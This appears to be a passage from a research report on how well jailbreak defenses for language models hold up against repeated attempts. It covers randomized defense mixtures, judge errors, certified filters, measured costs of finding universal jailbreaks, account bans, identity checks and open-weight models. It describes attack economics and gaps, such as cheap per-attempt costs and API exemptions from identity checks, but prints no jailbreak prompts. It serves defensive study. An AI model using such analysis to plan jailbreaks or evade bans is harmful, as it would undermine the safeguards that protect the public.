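Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth, a later defense of this kind that paraphrases the prompt five times and votes. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of single attempts from 50 to 33 percent. Over 100 attempts, it reduced the number of requests that succeeded at least once by only two on one model and four on the other. On Gemma, that number fell from 97 to 54. These results probably overstate the defense's value, because its internal judge saw the undisguised request, which a real service wouldn't have.

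### Choosing among jailbreak defenses at random

To answer the main question, a tester would choose randomly among two or more jailbreak defenses for each request, then compare the attacker's success against this mixture with success against the best single defense, for one attempt and for many. A short search found no published test of this kind.

The closest idea in the literature is the moving target defense. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a version in which the service picks one of several language models at random to answer each query. According to the survey, this greatly reduces both successful attacks and refusals but requires more computation. The passage gives no figures and doesn't distinguish one attempt from repeated attempts. Two papers on moving target defenses for language models, *Jailbreaker in Jail*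 (2023) and *FlexLLM* (2024), may be more relevant.

Researchers have run related experiments instead. Some tested randomized separators, where the defense is drawn at random, but they tested them against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and the attacks didn't try to guess which defense was drawn. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests many combinations of defenses against 19 attacks, but every combination stacks its defenses rather than choosing among them at random.

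Zhang and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B against both SAGE and Llama Guard 3, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. These results allow a rough calculation.

| Attack | Requests lost with SAGE | Requests lost with Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised request, same prompt each time | 67 | 13 |
| Undisguised request, spelling varied each time | 3 | 16 |
| Disguised request, wording varied each time | 74 | 57 |

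Mixing the two defenses gains almost nothing against the first two attacks, even though each defense does better where the other does worse, as in the running example. If the service drew one defense for each account and kept it, the best mixture against these two attacks would use Llama Guard 3 about 96 percent of the time and lose 15.4 requests, compared with 16 for Llama Guard 3 alone. The gain is small because SAGE is so weak against the first attack. Adding the third attack removes the gain entirely. It is the best attack against either defense, so the developer should always use Llama Guard 3 and lose 57 requests.

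The result comes from one small model and one pair of defenses, and the table doesn't give success rates for single attempts, where mixing might have looked better. Zhang and colleagues suggest stacking the two defenses instead, because each stops much of what gets past the other. They haven't tested whether the stack would stop the third attack, or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

### Judges that make mistakes

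Every figure in this section depends on a judge, whose errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* illustrates this with a judge that mistakes 1 percent of failed attempts for successes, and it assumes that these errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would slow the accumulation.

Such errors can hide the value of a mixture. Suppose the best single defense lets through 0.2 percent of attempts and a mixture halves that to 0.1 percent. Within 100 attempts, the attacker truly succeeds on 18 percent of requests against the single defense and 9.5 percent against the mixture. If the judge mistakes 1 percent of failed attempts for successes, the measured rates would be 70 and 67 percent. The tester would conclude that mixing made almost no difference, although it nearly halved the true success rate.

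Checking the flagged answers by hand helps only if the attack continues after a false alarm. In this example, only 9 percent of the answers flagged against the mixture are real successes. If the attack stops at the first flagged answer and a person then rejects the false ones, the reported success rate cannot exceed 9 percent, however many attempts the tester allows. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand and added rules to avoid stopping on false alarms, but some of their curves still leveled off. They attribute this to answers that they reclassified as failures after the attack had stopped, and warn that the plateau wrongly suggests a limit on the attack.

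The choice of judge matters more for some attacks than for others. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translating requests into less common languages had a 96 percent success rate when answers were checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent when a language model scored them using detailed instructions. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. Reasonable judges can also disagree. Zhang and colleagues had two automated judges score the same 310,000 answers, and the judges agreed on 87.6 percent. For one kind of attack, the choice of judge changed the results by up to 40 points in either direction.

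Jailbreaks that count as successes can also differ greatly in how much they help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues checked which of the answers their judge had counted as successes gave specific, usable details. An attack that succeeded on 67 requests on Llama-3.1-8B produced such details on 24. The count fell from 22 to 8 on Qwen and from 15 to 1 on Gemma. Retries still favored the attacker on Llama by this stricter measure, but the Gemma result is consistent with the attack giving no usable help.

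A simpler check is to divide the number of distinct answers to a request by the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues began doing this after they discovered that some of their answers were copies of a single attempt. A ratio near 1 means that the attempts were different. A low ratio may mean that the tester counted one attempt many times, but a filter that blocks everything also produces identical refusals, so the tester needs to look more closely before concluding that the test is invalid.

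### Certified error rates

A developer might hope to avoid these problems with a statistical guarantee. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) turn a general-purpose language model into a filter by writing instructions for it. They test candidate instructions on labeled examples and keep only those for which they can show, with 90 percent confidence, that the filter misses at most a chosen share of attacks, such as 10 percent. The filters stayed within their limits on new examples from the same source.

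The guarantee covers an average over attacks that are each tried once. A filter that misses 10 percent of attacks might let the same tenth through every time, or it might let through one in ten rewordings of every attack. After 100 rewordings, the attacker would succeed on 10 percent of requests in the first case and on practically all of them in the second. The guarantee is equally valid in both cases. Jawad and colleagues say it doesn't extend to repeated queries or to attackers who adapt.

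They also measured the effect of repeated queries on a test set of prompt injections. Two filters whose instructions other methods had optimized for average performance missed 37 and 33 percent of attacks on a single try. The first missed 80 percent within 40 attempts, and the second reached that rate within 100. A filter certified at 10 percent missed at most 7 percent within 100 attempts. However, it let through only 58 percent of harmless inputs, compared with 88 and 90 percent for the other two, so some of its robustness probably comes from blocking so much.

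These filters run at temperature 0, so resending exactly the same text doesn't help the attacker, and the certificate still holds in that narrow case. It would not hold for a mixture that picks a filter at random for each query. If two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks, with no overlap, an attacker who kept resending the same text would eventually get 20 percent of attacks past the mixture.

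## Deployed services: what a jailbreak costs and what gets an account banned

A real service falls between the one-shot game and the repeated game, depending on the price of an attempt, the chance that a failure leads to a ban, and the price of a new account. Outsiders have measured the price of an attempt fairly well, but for the other two they rely mostly on what developers choose to publish.

### The price of finding a jailbreak

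In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested the flagship models of four companies for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The group made 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, then tried each one on harmful requests in five areas, four on weapons and one on cyberattacks. It called a candidate universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in any one area. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, so the main expense is finding it.

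FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the averages by the counts gives a total of roughly $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. FAR.AI sent 40 requests per candidate in the first round alone, so an attempt cost at most 9 cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini, which is too little to deter most attackers.

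Jailbreaks cost even less for a skilled attacker. One experienced tester wrote another 500 candidates by hand, of which 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. At those rates, the tester needs one to three candidates on average to find a universal jailbreak, so a ban after the first few failures would often come too late.

Resending undisguised requests rarely worked. FAR.AI sent 360 harmful requests ten times each to every model. Grok gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude on none. The small open models in earlier experiments complied far more often, though usually after many more attempts.

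FAR.AI also counted how often a service's filters rejected these plain requests before the model saw them. It notes that a filter could block a request on one run and pass it on another, but this appears to have been uncommon. The requests were in groups of 36, and 15 of the 16 rejection rates between 0 and 100 percent match a whole number of requests out of 36, such as 80.6 percent (29 of 36). We would expect this if the filters gave each request the same result every time, or if FAR.AI counted each request only once. If a developer replaced such a consistent filter with one picked at random from several for each request, attackers could gain by resending the same text.

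### How the dollar figure is built

The $58 and $278 are average costs per jailbreak found. An attacker needs only one, so FAR.AI also estimates what a careful attacker would spend to find it. It multiplies the average price of an answer by the number of requests used to test each candidate and by the number of candidates tried before one works. FAR.AI then raises the estimate if the successful candidates are mostly variations on one idea.

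The hypothetical attacker tests each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to be fairly sure that they are universal. If one candidate in ten passed the first check, the attacker would use 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate on average.

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
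|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |

An attacker who skipped the first check would pay between $719 and $954 in the four weaker areas on Grok, and between $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini. The $14,200 figure is a lower limit for cases where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. It is the same for all four models, and for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol it applies in every area, so it probably reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one defense.

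This calculation omits closed accounts, new accounts and identity checks, which could matter a great deal. About one random candidate in 16 was universal for Grok, so at 40 requests per candidate, finding a universal jailbreak takes more than 600 requests on average. If the service refused 500 of them and closed the account after one refusal in a hundred, the attacker would lose five accounts on average. At an assumed $20 per account, that would add $100 to the $58. A ban after one refusal in ten would add $1,000 instead.

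Other limitations could make FAR.AI's cost estimate too high or too low. Its automated judge missed about 24 percent of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, so universal jailbreaks may be more common and cheaper than reported. The estimate also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which FAR.AI considers more effective against strong defenses but much more expensive to run. Because the estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, FAR.AI recommends using it to compare models, not as an absolute price.

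A search that sets off hundreds of refusals is also easier to notice than a single bad request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across a service's traffic. Computer Weekly reports that the institute's testers found a way past every system they tested, but that the working time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

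### A success rate that counts effort

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measure effort by the number of calls to the target model, because each extra call gives the service another chance to notice the attack. They score a failed attack as 0 and a successful one as

1 − 0.2 × (n/M)²

where n is the number of calls after the first and M is the most the attack may make. A success on the first call scores 1, and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. They average the scores over all requests and report the result next to the ordinary success rate.

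A test of the measure used three older open models and 100 harmful requests. The score for GCG, which optimizes a nonsense string, fell from 46–54 percent to 39–45 percent. The score for PAIR, which rewrites a prompt over up to 20 rounds, fell from 17, 31 and 60 percent on the three models to 13.6, 24.8 and 48 percent. The score for an attack that sends a single persuasive prompt did not change.

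Each PAIR result is exactly 80 percent of the original because the program always ran all 20 rounds in these tests, so the discount can't show how soon a jailbreak would have worked. The GCG discount has a different problem. GCG needs access to the model's internals, so an attacker would run it on a private copy and make no calls that a service could detect.

The size of the discount is also a choice, and it implies different ban probabilities for different attacks. If each failure closes the account with probability b, the account survives n failures with probability (1 − b)^n. A 0.8 probability of surviving PAIR's 19 extra calls implies a b of about 1.2 percent, while the same probability over GCG's 249 extra calls implies about 0.09 percent. The formula therefore implies that each failure is 13 times less likely to lead to a ban with GCG than with PAIR. A developer who knew b could use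 the survival probability instead of the discount.

### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could estimate harm from the effort a jailbreak takes. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is a hypothetical assistant that could help an amateur with less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

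The developer first hires a red team to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests. This produces a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they got answered in a given time. When a tester would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds time to their total instead of banning them, because real bans would make the results more erratic. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check and open another account. Experts estimate the time for illegal methods, which the testers can't try.

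Safeguards are then modeled as a delay. Let Q be the number of requests an amateur makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) the number of days it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. With safeguards, the amateur needs r/Q + E(r) days instead of r/Q to reach the same chance of success, and many people give up before then. The annual risk is the number of people who try, times the damage from one success, times the average chance of success given how long people persist. Subtracting the risk in a world without the assistant gives the harm the assistant adds.

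To illustrate the value of a mixture under this model, suppose an amateur needs 90 answers, makes 3 requests a day, and has only attack X from the running example. Each ban delays the amateur by one day, and the share of people who persist for t days is e^(−t/60). All these numbers are invented.

| Chance that a failure closes the account | Days needed, defense A alone | Days needed, mixture | Share who persist, defense A alone | Share who persist, mixture |
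|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 39 | 56 | 52% | 39% |
| 1 | 120 | 293 | 14% | 0.8% |

Without bans, the mixture is worthless here, because the attacker can resend a failed prompt in seconds. It becomes valuable once each failure delays the attacker by days. Defense A alone is a poor choice against someone who has only X, so the table shows the most favorable case for the mixture.

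The safety case also has to cover a universal jailbreak that suddenly becomes public. In a simulation with example numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk would pass the acceptable level about three months later. The argument holds because their hypothetical developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and they don't cover harms that an attacker could cause with a few requests or within a few days.

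The red team's curves are the best-measured input. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is without the assistant. Tests of the assistant's dangerous abilities help estimate the chance of success with it. The risk model also relies on the assumptions that attempts are independent, that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. They describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

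### Bans, limits and identity checks

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. No other developer appears to publish a comparable total. The earlier figures below come from Anthropic (2025) for 2024 and from separate Anthropic reports for each half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
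| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic doesn't explain the eightfold rise between the last two periods. More misuse, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups could each have caused it. The grounds for a ban include breaking the usage policy, breaking the consumer or commercial terms, and using the service from an unsupported country. Anthropic doesn't report a separate count for jailbreaks, and it can warn or suspend a user instead of closing the account.

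About 3.5 percent of banned users appealed in the first half of 2026, and about one appeal in ten succeeded, compared with one in thirty during 2025. If the users who didn't appeal had been equally likely to win, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably lower, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but even the 42,000 overturned bans show that ordinary customers get banned under strict enforcement.

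Usage limits restrict attackers less directly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers to most plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 in early July and had to buy credits after that. A weekly allowance caps attempts, but it counts harmless and refused requests alike and resets every week, and anyone who buys credits can continue.

Identity checks could do more, because they make new accounts harder to get. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short news post, gives July 8, 2026 as the start date and says Anthropic requests a photo ID and a selfie when it suspects abuse or an underage user. A saved copy of the company's help page, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, adds that users may see the request when they access certain capabilities.

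The checks don't apply to corporate customers or to users of the API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. FAR.AI ran its whole test through APIs. So the customers who can most easily automate thousands of retries are exempt from the measure that would most increase the cost of a ban, although Anthropic can still close their accounts.

Anthropic restricts access to its most sensitive capabilities. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to a small group of approved organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Outsiders can't make repeated jailbreak attempts on Mythos 5 unless they first get an approved organization's access. This protects better than any randomized mixture of defenses, but only for a product that few people need.

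### Repairing reported jailbreaks

A jailbreak also loses value when the developer learns of it. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. By June 30 it had trained a new classifier, and it restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. The repair took less than the one-month response time in Clymer and colleagues' example, but nobody could use the model for most of the repair period.

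Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. How much this slows an attacker who keeps trying depends on whether the remaining failures are spread over all attempts or concentrated on a few prompts. Anthropic also says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker, and that less capable models could produce everything in the original report.

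When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The notice helps honest users understand what happened, but a developer who wanted to hide which component of a mixture was running would have to remove such notices or make them identical.

Outside testers supply many of the reports. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute describes finding attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and working with the companies to fix them. Anthropic also invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It says it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

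Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has four criteria. On one of them, a jailbreak scores low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second try. A mixture of two or three components would probably change that score little, since it at most doubles or triples the number of attempts. Another criterion is how easily people can obtain the technique, which a mixture does not affect.

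### What outsiders can't observe

Nobody outside the companies can calculate the ban probability b from these figures, because Anthropic publishes neither the number of accounts closed for jailbreak attempts nor the number of failed attempts. The 11.4 million bans could come from a service that closes an account after almost every serious attempt or from one that misses nearly all of them. An outsider could estimate b by attacking a service from many accounts, but this would break the service's terms, and the estimate would hold only until the developer changed its enforcement rules.

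The share of banned attackers who return is just as uncertain. A person who comes back with a different email address, phone number and payment card looks like a new customer, so even the developer may not know what that share is. Bans may also come late. Anthropic says some of its defenses analyze patterns of misuse after the fact, so an attacker can lose an account after a successful jailbreak as well as after a failed one. A ban after a success matters only to an attacker who still needs more answers.

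It is also unknown whether any developer chooses defenses at random. None appears to have announced doing so, and an outsider would find it hard to detect. If the same request sometimes passes and sometimes fails on one account, the service may be choosing a defense at random for each request, but ordinary sampling in the model or an update to a filter could also be the cause. If two accounts consistently get different verdicts, the service may have randomly assigned each a fixed defense, or it may have put stricter filters on an account with a bad record.

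Public information suggests that an attacker who can pay for API access and needs only one answer is probably closer to the repeated game. Each attempt costs cents, usage limits reset or can be lifted by paying more, and the identity checks don't apply to API access. An attacker with a personal account is somewhere between the two games, and could be close to the one-shot game if bans are frequent and the identity check is hard to fool. Developers can judge much more precisely where their own service falls, because they can count refusals, bans and repeated identities.

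### Models with public weights

None of these limits apply to a model whose weights, the numbers that define it, are public. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, so there is no account to close, no identity check, and no limit on attempts beyond the cost of computing. The attacker also controls the software around the model. If the developer ships it with a random choice of filters, the attacker can make the choice themselves or delete the filters, so randomizing gives no protection.

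FAR.AI's methods show how easily people can use such models this way. It used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write its technical test requests and the reference answers for grading. It also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because commercial models often refused.

Open models also limit how much a commercial developer gains from better defenses. An attacker who could get the same help from an open model has little reason to pay for a jailbreak of a closed one, whether it costs $58 or $14,200, so extra protection matters only for help that open models can't give. FAR.AI makes a similar point about closed models, that an attacker stopped by one company can try another. Doubling the cost of a jailbreak on the best-defended service may only send attackers to a cheaper one.
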